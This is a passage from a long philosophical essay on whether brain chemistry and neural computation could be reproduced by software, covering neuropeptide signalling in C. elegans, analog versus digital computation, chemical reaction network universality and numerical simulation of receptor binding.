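Much of what flows through the open channel is calcium, which can set off reactions that strengthen the synapse, for example by adding more glutamate receptors. This makes a simple kind of learning possible. In Dennett's example of the woman and the yellow car, suppose the sight of yellow at first had only a weak effect on the neurons that raise an alarm. When the car hit her, pain activated those neurons strongly while signals about the yellow were still arriving. The synapses carrying those signals would then have grown stronger, perhaps enough for the colour to set off the alarm by itself the next time. Real fear learning is more complicated, but NMDA receptors play a part in it. Thagard mentions evidence that blocking them in the amygdala,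 a region involved in fear, affects how a learned fear fades.

### Changing what a circuit does

Neuromodulators can change the behaviour of a whole circuit without changing its wiring. The classic example is the stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls the stomach muscles of crabs and lobsters. It produces a slow rhythm, with a cycle of several seconds or more, that moves teeth inside the stomach, and a faster one of about a second that pumps and filters the chewed food. The ganglion can keep producing rhythms in a dish, so experimenters can add one chemical at a time and record how each neuron responds.

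When experimenters cut off the neuromodulators supplied by the rest of the nervous system, the slow rhythm usually stops and the fast one slows or stops. Adding modulators can bring the rhythms back, but not always in the same form. In lobsters, dopamine, serotonin and octopamine (a relative of noradrenaline) each produce a different version of the fast rhythm, changing which neurons fire, how strongly and in what order. Under some conditions, a neuron can switch from one rhythm to the other.

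The modulators do this by acting on ion channels and synapses. One of them might strengthen some synapses, weaken others and cause a particular cell to fire in bursts. *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Randi, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of neuromodulation as strengthening or selecting connections from a menu of possible circuits. A complete diagram of the ganglion's neurons and synapses would not be enough to predict what the ganglion will do, because that also depends on which chemicals are present. This is strong evidence for P2, since the modulators change how a circuit turns inputs into outputs rather than only delivering inputs to it.

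### Signals that the wiring diagram misses

Biologists have known the wiring of the nematode worm *C. elegans* for decades. The worm has 302 neurons and about 2,300 synaptic connections, few enough for researchers to search systematically for signals that travel outside these connections.

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, mapped the possible routes for neuropeptides. They started from a laboratory screen that had tested more than 55,000 combinations of peptides and receptors to identify the ones that work together. They then used gene activity data to find which neurons make each peptide and which make its receptor. The map has a link from one neuron to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a matching receptor, and the peptide could plausibly diffuse between them.

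The stricter version of the map allows links only between neurons with fibres in the same bundle, yet it still contains 34% of all possible links, compared with 2.5% for the synaptic network. Only about 5% of the pairs of neurons with a peptide link also have a chemical synapse. Allowing links between any neurons in the same region of the body raises the share of possible links to 44%. In young worms, this means linking neurons over a distance of about 50 micrometres, according to *A gene expression atlas of a juvenile nervous system*.

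The peptide network is also less centralized. In the wiring diagram, 11 neurons form a densely interconnected core, while the core of the peptide network has 156, more than half of the worm's neurons. Some neurons that look isolated in the wiring diagram have many peptide links. For example, the two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses, but a worm dies without them, and the peptide map shows links between them and the rest of the nervous system in both directions.

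This map shows possible signals, since a neuron that makes a peptide may not release enough of it to have an effect. Randi and colleagues measured signals directly by using light to activate neurons one at a time in 113 worms and recording calcium levels, which indicate activity, in neurons across the head. Of the 23,433 pairs they tested, 1,310 (6%) met their strict standard for a functional connection. A model based on the wiring diagram poorly predicted the size of the responses.

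To test whether signalling outside synapses was part of the reason, the team repeated the experiment with mutant worms that have trouble releasing neuropeptides and some other modulators. In 53 pairs of neurons, there was a connection in normal worms and good evidence of no connection in the mutants. The neuron RID, for example, has only a few weak outgoing synapses, but activating it in normal worms produced strong responses in three types of neuron that should not have responded, according to the model. In the mutants, those responses were weaker or absent. Some signals of this kind took less than a second, which suggests that neuropeptides can act much like fast neurotransmitters as well as make slow adjustments.

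The 53 pairs are only 4% of the functional connections. Randi and colleagues regard this as a minimum, because many neurons probably communicate by both synapses and peptides, and their screen would miss those. Their overall figure of 6% is compatible with the 34% in the peptide map, because they looked only for responses within 30 seconds. A peptide that made a neuron slightly more excitable for an hour would not have counted. The worms were also immobilized, and their genetic modifications made them less active than normal. The results may not apply to larger animals, mainly because of size. A peptide can cross a worm's head by diffusing a short distance, and the researchers point out that this kind of signalling might be slower or weaker in a mammal's brain.

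Sunil, Benali and Moutuou (2026) built on the peptide map in *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling*. They compared 54,035 potential peptide links with a model of how signals spread through the worm's synapses, including by indirect routes. About one in eight of the links (6,759) lay entirely outside the synaptic routes. Neurons that the worm needs for feeding and survival, including the CAN neurons, had the most of these links. Because the map is inferred, the analysis can't confirm that any particular link is in use.

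Some evidence also suggests that dense peptide networks occur in more than one species. *Divergence in neuronal signaling pathways despite conserved neuronal identity among Caenorhabditis species* compared three related worm species and found that only 2% to 8% of each species' peptide links were unique to it. De La Cruz Rothenfusser, Yáñez-Guerra and colleagues (2026), in *Dense and distributed neuropeptide network in the nerve net of Hydra vulgaris*, found a dense network in a much more distant animal, a brainless freshwater relative of jellyfish.

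### Thagard's argument

In 2002, long before these maps existed, Thagard argued that a neural network's computation depends on the internal processing of its neurons, its topography (which cells can affect which) and its timing. He also argued that molecules affect all three.

In many models, a neuron just adds up its inputs and produces an output. A real cell contains around a billion protein molecules of about 10,000 kinds, and enzymes can switch many of them on or off by adding a phosphate group. Thagard compares the cell to a computer, with incoming molecules as inputs and outgoing ones as outputs. He cites a proof that chemical reactions can carry out any operation of a Turing machine, the idealized computer Alan Turing described in the 1930s. That proof concerns what chemistry can do in principle, so it doesn't establish that neurons use their proteins this way.

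Chemicals affect topography because they can reach cells that synapses don't. A signal from the hypothalamus can lead the adrenal glands to release hormones, which travel through the blood back to the brain and affect different neurons. Nitric oxide, a gas that some neurons produce, diffuses through membranes to many nearby cells. Thagard quotes a conjecture by the neuroscientist Christof Koch that learning may therefore alter groups of neighbouring synapses together, whereas most models alter each one separately. Chemicals also affect timing, because a network that has them can respond to events over days as well as milliseconds. A model with only spikes has no obvious counterpart to the slower changes.

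The worm studies support the point about topography particularly well. Thagard doesn't think every model of the mind has to include molecules. He compares models to maps, which need more detail for some purposes than for others. But he also argues that molecules greatly increase estimates of the brain's computing power, and he draws the much stronger conclusion that we should not expect computers to have anything like human consciousness, because it is tied to human emotions and so to "our peculiar brain chemistry".

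This doesn't follow from his evidence. The evidence supports P2, but it doesn't show that only these chemicals could shape the processing in this way, or that consciousness depends on more than the processing. He allows that the brain "might have evolved with purely electrical pathways" instead of those that use particular neurotransmitters. He also recommends modelling the brain's molecules on computers, in the hope of explaining the origins of emotional consciousness. Both remarks are compatible with his conclusion, but they fit better with the view that the chemicals matter because of what they do.

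### Chemistry or organization?

We can describe much of what these chemicals contribute to processing without naming them. The Hill equation contains a concentration, but an electronic amplifier could follow the same curve with voltages. A circuit could also follow the NMDA receptor's rule, responding only when two signals arrive close together and then strengthening a connection. A stored quantity that fades over hours could represent a slow chemical change.

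A signal's effect depends on the match between molecule and receptor, so a different molecule with a suitably different receptor could have the same effect. Acetylcholine often excites cells, but Randi and colleagues found that activating a worm neuron that releases it inhibited another neuron, which has an acetylcholine receptor that lets in negative ions. An engineer might use numbered labels instead of molecules, with each component responding only to the numbers on its list.

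Broadcasting signals and reconfiguring circuits are also forms of organization. *Ising dynamics on multilayer networks with heterogeneous layers* (2025) represents the worm's nervous system as two layers of links among 281 neurons, one for synapses and one for neuropeptides and related modulators. The model uses rules from the physics of magnets and treats each neuron as having one of two states, so it leaves out nearly all of the biochemistry. But it includes the extra signal routes that the wiring diagram lacked.

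Copying the full organization would be much harder. Molecules from many cells mix in the same fluid, and one peptide may activate several kinds of receptor with different strengths. In the map by Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues, as many as 18 peptide–receptor pairs connect the same two types of neuron. The pattern of effects depends on the shapes of the molecules, the spaces between the cells and how quickly enzymes break the peptides down. All of this could still count as organization, but it is no longer obvious that another medium could share organization this detailed.

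Some effects of neurotransmitters and hormones are physical, like the contraction of the uterus in childbirth. Adrenaline makes the liver release glucose into the blood, and no signal could replace that glucose, because muscles use it as fuel.

Steroid hormones are a harder case because they can lead a cell to build parts that handle later signals. When oestradiol changes the activity of a gene, a neuron may build more receptors of a certain kind and become more sensitive. A program could represent this by increasing a number, and the simulated neuron would then respond more strongly without having built anything. This difference doesn't matter if experience depends only on how neurons respond, but it might if experience depends on being made of living cells that build and replace their own parts, as some biological naturalists suspect.

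## Digital, analog and neural computation

Someone who accepts that the brain's chemicals process information might still doubt that software could do the same processing, because brains and laptops seem to compute differently. People often call computers digital and the brain analog. But "analog" has two meanings that are easy to confuse, and some researchers think neural computation is neither digital nor analog.

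### Two contrasts

A digital computer manipulates strings of discrete states that are easy to tell apart, such as high and low voltages. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, its operations depend on each state's position in the string. In binary notation, the last position stands for ones, and the positions to its left stand for twos, fours, eights and so on. So 1001 is nine (8 + 1) and 1010 is ten (8 + 2), though both strings contain two 1s and two 0s.

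Analog computers were dominant for several decades, until digital ones became cheap enough to replace them. In the differential analyzer, which the engineer Vannevar Bush described in 1931, a small wheel rested on a large disk that turned at a constant speed. The further the wheel was from the centre of the disk, the faster it turned. The machine could calculate the area under a curve by sliding the wheel in and out to follow the curve's height and counting the wheel's turns. Later analog computers did similar calculations with voltages.

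Maley (2020), in *Analog Computation and Representation*, argues that analog computation does not require continuous quantities, which can take any value within a range. People usually define it by such quantities because wheels and voltages can vary smoothly, but Maley points out that some analog computers had parts that were not continuous. One was a rotating switch whose output jumped between fixed voltages, such as from 9.6 volts to 7.5. Engineers used such parts to model sudden changes because the small errors in a smooth approximation could build up over a calculation.

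In Maley's view, these machines are all analog because they represent a number by the size of a physical quantity. For example, nine volts might represent nine, and ten volts ten. A digital computer represents a number by its digits, so going from nine to ten (1001 to 1010 in binary) raises one voltage, lowers another and leaves two unchanged. Whether a signal is discrete or continuous is therefore a separate question from whether it represents things by magnitude or by symbols.

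In Maley's exact definition, a representation is analog if the amount of some property P specifies a quantity Q, and P is a monotonic function of Q. "Monotonic" means that as Q increases, P moves in only one direction, though it may sometimes stay the same. The definition also includes a resolution, r. If two values of P differ by at least r, the larger must represent a larger Q (or a smaller Q, if P falls as Q rises). Differences smaller than r count as noise.

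A mercury thermometer meets this definition because the mercury rises with the temperature. It would still be analog if the mercury moved in one-degree steps. The second hand of a ticking clock also moves in steps, but a larger angle stands for more time, so it is analog with a resolution of one second. A digital clock is not analog, because no physical quantity in its display has to increase when 9:59 changes to 10:00.

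A slide rule multiplies numbers by adding lengths. Each number's distance along the scale is proportional to its logarithm, and adding the logarithms of two numbers gives the logarithm of their product. On a 10-centimetre scale that runs from 1 to 10, the 2 is 3.0 centimetres from the start and the 3 is 4.8 centimetres. Sliding one scale along another adds these lengths to make 7.8 centimetres, where the 6 is marked.

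For Maley, computing also requires a mechanism that manipulates a representation by changing the property that represents. A slide rule in use meets this requirement because the user moves the lengths that stand for numbers. The mercury in a thermometer simply expands, so a thermometer doesn't meet it, although very simple devices are hard to classify.

| Device | How it varies | How it represents | Does it compute? |
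|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury thermometer | Continuously | By magnitude (height) | No |
| Slide rule | Continuously | By magnitude (length) | Yes, in use |
| Ticking clock with hands | In steps | By magnitude (angle) | Debatable |
| Digital clock | In steps | By symbols (digits) | Debatable |

Some philosophers call anything discrete digital. John Haugeland said that a device much like the rotating switch was as digital as a stack of silver dollars. Maley replies that this usage makes it hard to explain how engineers built hybrid machines. To connect an analog part to a digital one, they needed a converter to turn, say, seven volts into four separate voltages representing 0111. The rotating switch could connect to other analog parts without one. That is a good reason to adopt Maley's usage for machines, and the choice of usage also matters for the brain, because spikes are discrete.

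### Are spikes digits?

The idea that the brain is digital began with the observation that a neuron either fires a spike or doesn't. In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts used Alan Turing's notion of computation to describe networks of such neurons. In a simple version of their model, a neuron fires if enough of its inputs are active at once. A neuron with two inputs works as an AND gate if it needs both to be active, and as an OR gate if it needs only one. With the addition of inputs that prevent firing, networks of these neurons can compute any logical function. Brette calls this one of the founding results of computational neuroscience in his book *The brain in theory*, excerpted in The Transmitter. According to Piccinini and Scarantino, McCulloch and Pitts's theory also greatly influenced the design of computers.

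The mathematician John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, was also one of the first people to compare brains with computers in detail. In his 1948 lecture *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he compared the nerve impulse to a binary digit but found both digital and analog elements in the nervous system. He saw hormones as an exception to the digital picture, saying that much of what happens in an organism is "dependent on the general chemical composition of the blood stream" or of other bodily fluids.

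Piccinini and the biophysicist Sonya Bahar go further in *Neural Computation and the Computational Theory of Cognition* (2013) and argue that even the spikes are not digital. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Neural processes are computations in the generic sense.
2. Digital computation requires strings of digits.
3. Analog computation requires continuous signals.
4. Typical neural signals are trains of spikes, which are discrete events, so they are not continuous.
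5. Spike trains also vary by degrees, as continuous signals do, so they are not strings of digits.
6. Neural computation is therefore neither digital nor analog, but a kind of its own.

The fifth step needs the most defence. Piccinini's blog post *Neural Representations Are Observable, and Neural Computation Is Sui Generis* supports it by pointing out that neural computations depend on how often neurons fire or on exactly when they fire. Edgar Adrian and Yngve Zotterman discovered that firing rates matter in early recordings from the sensory nerves of frog muscles, where stronger stimulation changed how often the fibres fired. *Philosophy of the Spike* describes a long, unsettled dispute about whether the timing of individual spikes matters too. Piccinini and Bahar don't need to take sides, because rates and times both vary by degrees.

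Spike trains differ from digital codes even when a researcher writes them as strings of digits, with 1 for each one-millisecond slot that contains a spike and 0 for each slot that doesn't. If only the firing rate matters, 1001 and 1010 have the same effect on the next neuron because each contains two spikes, whereas a digital computer must treat them as different numbers, nine and ten. If timing matters, the digits can leave out something important, because a spike may have a different effect when it arrives slightly earlier in the same slot. A computer's internal clock sets its slots, and its parts ignore small variations within them, but the slots in a spike train are the researcher's choice. Spike trains are also much less repeatable than computer codes. *Thermodynamic Formalism in Neuronal Dynamics and Spike Train Statistics* notes that the same stimulus produces different trains on different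 occasions, even under controlled conditions.

The argument is about neural computation in general and allows exceptions. Piccinini thinks some neural processes might turn out to be digital, or nearly so. Others seem to be analog even in the traditional sense. Most neurons in the retina don't fire spikes, and Gebicke-Haerter (2023), in *The computational power of the human brain*, reports analog processing at electrical synapses. The argument's first step is also open to question, because Wajnerman Paz denies that all information processing is generic computation.

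### Two ways for the brain to be analog

Few specialists now argue that neural computation is generally digital. Whether it is analog depends largely on the definition of "analog". Maley thinks a signal made of discrete events can be analog, and so rejects the third step of Piccinini and Bahar's argument.

In *How (and Why) to Think that the Brain is Literally a Computer* (2022), Maley gives the example of moths that bats hunt by echolocation. A moth's ear responds to a bat's calls with spikes, which become more frequent as the sound gets louder. The moth steers away from a faint sound, but when the sound is loud, the bat is close, and the moth starts to fly erratically or folds its wings. This is analog computation by Maley's definition, because the firing rate represents loudness by magnitude and neural circuits use it to choose between the two ways of escaping.

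Piccinini accepts this conclusion, given how Maley defines the word. Their remaining disagreement is about whether every computation manipulates representations. Maley thinks it does, while Piccinini thinks a system can compute with signals that don't represent anything. Maley also allows that some neural computations may be neither analog nor digital.

Shagrir (2010), in *Brains as analog-model computers*, gives a different account of what makes a brain analog. An "analog-model" computer is one whose workings mirror mathematical relations in whatever it represents, and it can be discrete or continuous. The control of eye movements is an example. To keep the eyes still after they have moved, the brain needs a signal for their position, but the commands that move them specify velocity. A group of cells in the brainstem produces the position signal by adding up the velocity signals over time.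 An eye's position is its velocity added up over time, so the relation between the two neural signals mirrors the relation between the eye's velocity and its position.

This requires more than Maley's definition does. A firing rate can rise and fall with loudness even if no relation among neural signals matches a relation among sounds. But neither account requires neurons, and Bush's wheel also turned a rate into a running total.

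### Biological computationalism

In a 2026 journal article, Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru argue for what they call "biological computationalism", the view that the brain computes, but in a way that conventional computers don't. In their summary for Research in Estonia, *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness*, they say that biological computation has three defining properties.

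Neural computation is a hybrid of discrete events and continuous changes. A neuron's voltage rises and falls continuously until it crosses a threshold, and the neuron then fires a spike, a discrete event that changes the voltages of other cells. Computing systems in general may have reason to combine the two. *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that an instruction such as "if x is greater than zero, do this; otherwise, do that" needs a sudden change of state, which smoothly varying quantities don't provide.

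The second property is "scale inseparability". Programmers can usually ignore the transistors in a laptop, because the software is the same whichever chip runs it. Milinkovic and Aru think the brain has no such boundary between software and hardware, because ion channels, branches of neurons, circuits and the whole brain all affect one another, so changing the "implementation" changes the computation. They write that "the algorithm is the substrate". Maley (2021), in *The Physicality of Representation*, reaches a similar view using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the representations and steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry them out. Maley argues that the last two levels merge in analog computation, because the physical quantity itself does the representing.

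The third property is that biological computation is "metabolically grounded". The brain has to run on very little energy, and Milinkovic and Aru say this limits what it can represent, how it learns and which patterns of activity are stable. They suggest that the close connections between scales are partly a way of saving energy.

They claim that if consciousness depends on this kind of computation, an artificial system would need the same kind, perhaps in a new material. Better programs on ordinary digital hardware might then never be enough for consciousness, however capable they became. They don't conclude that only living things can be conscious.

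### A difference of degree?

Digital computers also depend on continuous physical quantities. The voltage in a transistor has to pass through many intermediate values when it switches between high and low. A synopsis of von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, reproduced in Alex's Notes, mentions the "mixed" character of all components, artificial as well as natural. A laptop is therefore hybrid too, if being hybrid means combining discrete events with continuous physics.

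A computer can be digital even though its voltages vary continuously, because designers build its gates to ignore voltage differences within set ranges. A typical logic chip might treat anything below 0.8 volts as a 0 and anything above 2 volts as a 1, so 0.1 volts and 0.3 volts lead to the same output. A cell, by contrast, can make use of differences in dopamine concentration. If n is 1 in the Hill equation, 10 nanomolar of dopamine fills about 29% of D2 receptors and 20 nanomolar fills about 44%. Maley adds that a single binary digit is a discrete analog representation, since the higher voltage stands for the larger number, but the whole string is digital because the positions of the digits matter.

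A better version of the objection is about noise. Von Neumann observed that an analog machine never produces exactly the right product of two numbers, because of random fluctuations. In the electrical analog devices of his day, these were rarely much smaller than 1 part in 100. Digital machines also make errors, because they round off long numbers, but in a ten-digit machine these are around 1 part in 10 billion. He concluded that the difference in noise was quantitative, not qualitative. *Biological computation and the nature of software* (2025), a post on the blog SelfAwarePatterns, applies similar reasoning to Milinkovic and Aru, arguing that neural processing already varies from one occasion to the next, so a digital version need only keep its rounding errors smaller than that variation.

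This is a strong reply to the view that the brain depends on infinitely precise quantities. It doesn't show that the two kinds of machine work the same way, and Milinkovic and Aru could accept all of it.

SelfAwarePatterns also argues that the brain isn't special in lacking a division between software and hardware. A running program is a physical configuration of the machine, so in a laptop too "the algorithm is always the substrate". One reader objected that the changes made by loading a program are easy to reverse, while a brain permanently alters its own hardware in normal use. That difference is real but a matter of degree, because some synaptic changes fade within minutes and others last for years. Milinkovic and Aru need the stronger claim that no description of the brain's processing at one scale could leave out the details below it. That claim is empirical, and it could be true of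 some brain processes and false of others.

Their third property has a different problem. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a post on the NESS's neuroscience blog, accepts that energy limits have shaped the brain but suggests that they may be incidental to consciousness. The limits do affect the brain's processing in a way that has no close parallel in a laptop. A person with very low blood sugar becomes confused, whereas a laptop with a low battery may slow down but still calculates correctly. This shows that the brain's computation depends on its energy supply, but it takes another argument to show that experience requires such dependence.

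### Glutamate and leptin

Most of this debate is about spikes, and chemical levels need separate treatment. At an ordinary synapse, a spike either releases a burst of glutamate or fails to. Although this looks digital, the bursts, like spikes, don't form strings of digits, because the next neuron responds to how many arrive and when. Within each burst, the glutamate concentration varies by degrees. At its peak, a gap 300 nanometres across contains roughly 900 molecules, so the concentration is not strictly continuous, but one molecule more or less changes it by only about 0.1%.

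The retina is a clearer case. Its light-sensitive cells release glutamate steadily in the dark and less of it as the light gets brighter, without firing spikes. This signal is analog in the traditional sense, if we ignore that glutamate comes in discrete molecules. It is also analog in Maley's sense, because the magnitude of the concentration represents brightness, and his definition allows this relationship to be inverse.

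Leptin is a hormone that fat cells release into the blood. People with more body fat generally have more leptin, and neurons in the hypothalamus use it to help regulate hunger. A millilitre of blood contains hundreds of billions of leptin molecules, so for practical purposes the level is continuous. It isn't digital, because a single level has no separate positions like the digits in a number. A cell with a steep, switch-like response could turn the level into something like a 0 or a 1, but that would be only one digit rather than a string of digits.

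Leptin fits Maley's definition fairly well, but during a fast its level can drop within a day or two, long before most of the fat has gone. It may therefore represent fat only coarsely, or represent something else, such as how well the body is maintaining its energy supply. The rise in leptin as fat accumulates is also more like mercury expanding in a thermometer than like a slide rule multiplying. On Maley's account, computation would begin when neurons combine the leptin signal with others.

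Hormone levels can also take part in the kind of computation that Shagrir describes. Suppose that a gland releases a hormone at a rate R, and the body removes it at a rate proportional to the current level, L. Then:

rate of change of L = R − kL

Here k sets how fast the body clears the hormone. L is a running total of past release in which older release counts for less. If half of the hormone disappears every hour, an amount released an hour ago counts half as much as one released now, and one released two hours ago counts a quarter as much. L is therefore a leaky version of Bush's wheel. If each release stood for a stressful event, the level would represent how much stress there had been lately, and its rise and decay would mirror how recent events matter more than old ones.

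Milinkovic and Aru would add that such a level both represents something and affects when neurons fire. The neurons can in turn change how much hormone the gland releases, and a steroid hormone can alter their later responses. On Milinkovic and Aru's account, the leaky total is one part of a hybrid process that runs across several scales.

### What a difference in kind shows

A slide rule and a pocket calculator perform different kinds of computation, yet both can multiply 2 by 3 and get 6. Bush's disks and a modern program can likewise find the area under the same curve, within their limits of precision. So even if neural computation is a distinct kind, a digital computer might still produce the same results. Whether it can do this for everything brain chemistry does depends on the power of digital computers, however "analog" is defined.

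The definitions also don't involve feeling. *Analog* means representing by magnitude, or varying continuously. A thermometer does both, so neither is enough for experience unless thermometers have experiences. To infer a difference in experience from a difference in the kind of computation, a critic of the argument needs the further premise that experience requires one kind and not another. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* (2026) makes a parallel point about simulated metabolism, which can differ physically from real metabolism and still perform a similar function.

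Campero and colleagues pointed out that someone who does accept the further premise can keep P3 and reject only P5 if the kind of computation counts as part of the processing.

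## Whether a digital computer can reproduce what brain chemistry does

The first half of P5 is the claim that software on a digital computer can do the same processing as the brain. To reproduce the chemical part of that processing, a program would have to respond to signals as the brain does, for instance by releasing as much simulated dopamine after a series of spikes as a real neuron would. It would also have to reproduce how concentrations change over time, including how long the changes take.

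"Simulation" has two senses here, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. One digital computer can simulate another by computing exactly the same function, as when a laptop runs a game written for an old console. A weather model simulates the weather in a looser sense, because its output is an approximate description of what the air will do. Most neural processes aren't digital, so a simulation of brain chemistry would be more like the weather model. How close could the approximation get, and what would it cost? (Whether a system that matched the brain's behaviour would have experiences is a separate question.)

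### Computing with chemicals

Some of the evidence that chemistry and software are equally powerful comes from proofs that chemicals can run programs. The proofs concern chemical reaction networks, which are lists of kinds of molecule and the reactions among them. In the standard model, the rate of each reaction is its rate constant multiplied by the concentrations of the molecules that react, so doubling one concentration doubles the rate.

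Huang, Klinge and colleagues (2018), in *Real-Time Computability of Real Numbers by Chemical Reaction Networks*, give a very small example. Molecules of a substance X appear at a constant rate of 1, and pairs of them turn into single molecules with a rate constant of 2. If x is the concentration of X, then:

dx/dt = 1 − 2x²

x rises from zero until the gains and losses balance at 1/√2, or about 0.707. The network has calculated a square root, represented as a concentration instead of digits.

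A system is Turing universal if it can compute whatever a Turing machine can. As proof that chemistry is universal, Thagard cited a 1997 paper by Marcelo Magnasco, who designed logic gates out of chemical reactions and showed that they could form circuits of any size. But Huang and colleagues point out that his proof covers only finite circuits. A circuit for adding ten-digit numbers can't add eleven-digit ones, while a single program can add numbers of any length. In the terms of a talk by Fages (2023), Magnasco's result provides a circuit for each input, but universality requires one circuit that works for every input.

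Fages, Le Guludec and colleagues (2017), in *Strong Turing Completeness of Continuous Chemical Reaction Networks*, supplied the missing proof for continuous concentrations. A network with a finite number of substances can compute any function of real numbers that a Turing machine can, even if no reaction involves more than two molecules at a time. Hemery and Fages (2022), in *Algebraic Biochemistry*, explain how to read the answer. One substance's concentration approaches the correct value, while another's falls towards zero and gives an upper limit on the remaining error. When the second concentration reaches 0.001, the first is within 0.001 of the answer. Calabrese and Doty (2024), in *Rate-independent continuous inhibitory chemical reaction networks are Turing-universal*, proved Turing universality for networks whose results don't depend on how fast the reactions run, provided that some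 molecules can block reactions.

Real molecules come in whole numbers and react at random moments. In *Computation with Finite Stochastic Chemical Reaction Networks* (2008), Soloveichik, Cook and colleagues showed how such molecules could imitate a register machine, a very simple computer that stores whole numbers in registers. The machine can add 1 to a register, or subtract 1 unless the register is at zero, in which case it goes to a different step of the program. In the chemical version, the number in each register is the number of molecules of one substance, and a single marker molecule indicates which step the program has reached.

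Adding is easy, because the marker can turn into the next marker plus one more register molecule. Subtracting is harder because a reaction can't directly detect that a substance is absent. The marker can either react with a register molecule and remove it, or change on its own into the marker for "the register was empty". If it changes on its own while there are still register molecules, the computation goes wrong. The probability of this is:

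error = wrong rate / (right rate + wrong rate)

If the right reaction is 99 times as fast as the wrong one, the error rate is 1% per step, and the chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake is about 37%. Soloveichik and colleagues therefore designed a network in which errors become rarer as the computation goes on, which keeps the total probability of error below any chosen limit, however long the program runs. The limit can't be zero, because error-free universal computation is impossible for a network of this kind.

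The design would be extremely wasteful, because a network might need about 10³⁰ molecules to store 100 bits in the count of one substance, roughly as many as in 38 tonnes of water. The model also assumes an unlimited supply of energy and raw materials.

Natural networks can also adjust their output when their input changes, as a cell must when hormone levels rise and fall. Hemery and Fages note that theoretical networks built to compute a function often can't do this because they use up their input. Hemery and Fages also proved that a network can reliably settle on a function's output for its current input if the function is algebraic, meaning defined by a polynomial equation, but not otherwise. The Hill equation is algebraic if n is a whole number, but the cosine function isn't.

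### From chemistry to software

These results show that chemistry is at least as powerful as a Turing machine. P5 requires the converse, that a Turing machine is at least as powerful as chemistry. A smartphone can do everything a pocket calculator can, but it doesn't follow that the calculator can do everything the phone can.

The converse is often true for the mathematical model. Huang and colleagues show that if the rate constants are whole numbers and the concentrations never exceed some limit, a digital computer can calculate the concentrations to any precision in polynomial time, which means the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The restriction to whole numbers isn't serious, because biologists measure rate constants to only a few digits, and changing the unit of time can turn such numbers into whole ones.

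But a neuron is not a well-mixed solution that obeys these equations exactly. To say that a computer could simulate the actual molecules, we need an assumption about physics, known as the physical Church–Turing thesis. (The original Church–Turing thesis is about what a person could calculate by following rules with pencil and paper.) Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish three versions:

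| Version | Claim |
|---|---|
| Modest | A Turing machine can compute every function that any physical computing system computes |
| Bold | A universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any chosen degree of accuracy |
| Super-bold | A Turing machine can also answer every question about a physical system's behaviour, such as whether the solar system will stay stable forever |

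P5 needs the bold version to hold only for brains, and only to the accuracy that matters for the brain's processing. The modest version would not be enough if some of the brain's chemistry isn't computation, and P5 doesn't need the super-bold version. Soloveichik and colleagues point out that no program can determine, for every network of randomly occurring reactions, whether it is likely ever to reach a given state, but a program can simulate any of these networks one reaction at a time.

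Copeland and Shagrir regard all three versions as open empirical hypotheses. Some possible counterexamples have little to do with brains, such as a computer that runs forever while an observer near a huge rotating black hole waits only an hour for the result. The physicist Roger Penrose made a more relevant conjecture, that some mathematical insights are beyond any algorithm. If he is right and brain processes produce those insights, the bold thesis is false. Copeland and Shagrir call the conjecture highly controversial, and the ordinary chemistry of receptors and hormones gives no reason to believe it.

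A simulation can reproduce randomness in brain chemistry by drawing random numbers that match the probability of each event. If the chemistry is truly random, two identical brains in identical surroundings would match each other no more closely than that. A truly random process that ran forever would almost certainly produce a sequence that no Turing machine could generate, because there are more infinite sequences than programs. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia argues, this isn't extra computing power, because no one can use a random process to get the right answers to a problem.

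The other worry is that brain chemistry might depend on quantities with infinitely many decimal places, which could in principle encode the answers to questions that no program can answer. However, there is no evidence that any physical system can set or measure a quantity with unlimited precision, and brain chemistry is far less precise than that. The number of glutamate molecules in a synaptic gap, about 900, varies randomly by around its square root, which is 30 molecules or about 3%. As SelfAwarePatterns pointed out, a simulation's rounding errors need only be smaller than the noise.

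### Simulating a receptor

Consider a group of receptors exposed to a steady concentration of a neurotransmitter. Let b be the fraction that have bound a molecule. Suppose that free receptors bind at a rate of 1 per millisecond, and bound ones let go at the same rate. Then, with time in milliseconds:

db/dt = (1 − b) − b

This is a special case of an equation that Hemery and Fages use for a receptor. If no receptors are bound at the start, the exact solution is b = (1 − e^(−2t))/2, which approaches 0.5. After 1 millisecond, b is 0.432.

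A computer can approximate this without the exact solution by assuming the rate stays constant for a short time, updating b, and then calculating a new rate. The rate is 1 at first, so after a step of 0.1 milliseconds b becomes 0.1. The rate is now 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so the next step takes b to 0.18. The rate then becomes 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64, which takes b to 0.244. After ten steps b is 0.446, which is slightly too high because the true rate falls during each step.

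| Method | Rate calculations | b at 1 ms | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | None | 0.4323 | None |
| Steps of 0.1 ms | 10 | 0.4463 | 0.0140 |
| Steps of 0.01 ms | 100 | 0.4337 | 0.0014 |
| Steps of 0.001 ms | 1,000 | 0.4325 | 0.0001 |
| Steps of 0.1 ms, using the rate at the middle of each step | 20 | 0.4313 | 0.0011 |

Making the steps ten times shorter reduces the error about tenfold but takes ten times as many calculations. A better method, which estimates the rate at the middle of each step, takes two calculations per step but gives a slightly smaller error with 20 calculations than the simple method does with 100.

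Even the largest of these errors may not matter. In a patch of 100 independent receptors, chance alone would make the bound fraction vary by about 0.05, more than three times the error from the 0.1-millisecond steps. A modeller can include this variation by simulating each binding and release individually. Suppose that 40 of the 100 receptors are bound. The 60 free ones bind at a total rate of 60 per millisecond, and the 40 bound ones release their molecules at a total rate of 40 per millisecond. The next event comes after 0.01 milliseconds on average and has a 60% chance of being a binding. The program draws a random waiting time and a random event with these probabilities, updates the count and repeats. Biologists commonly use this method, Gillespie's algorithm, when there are few molecules.

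### Chaos

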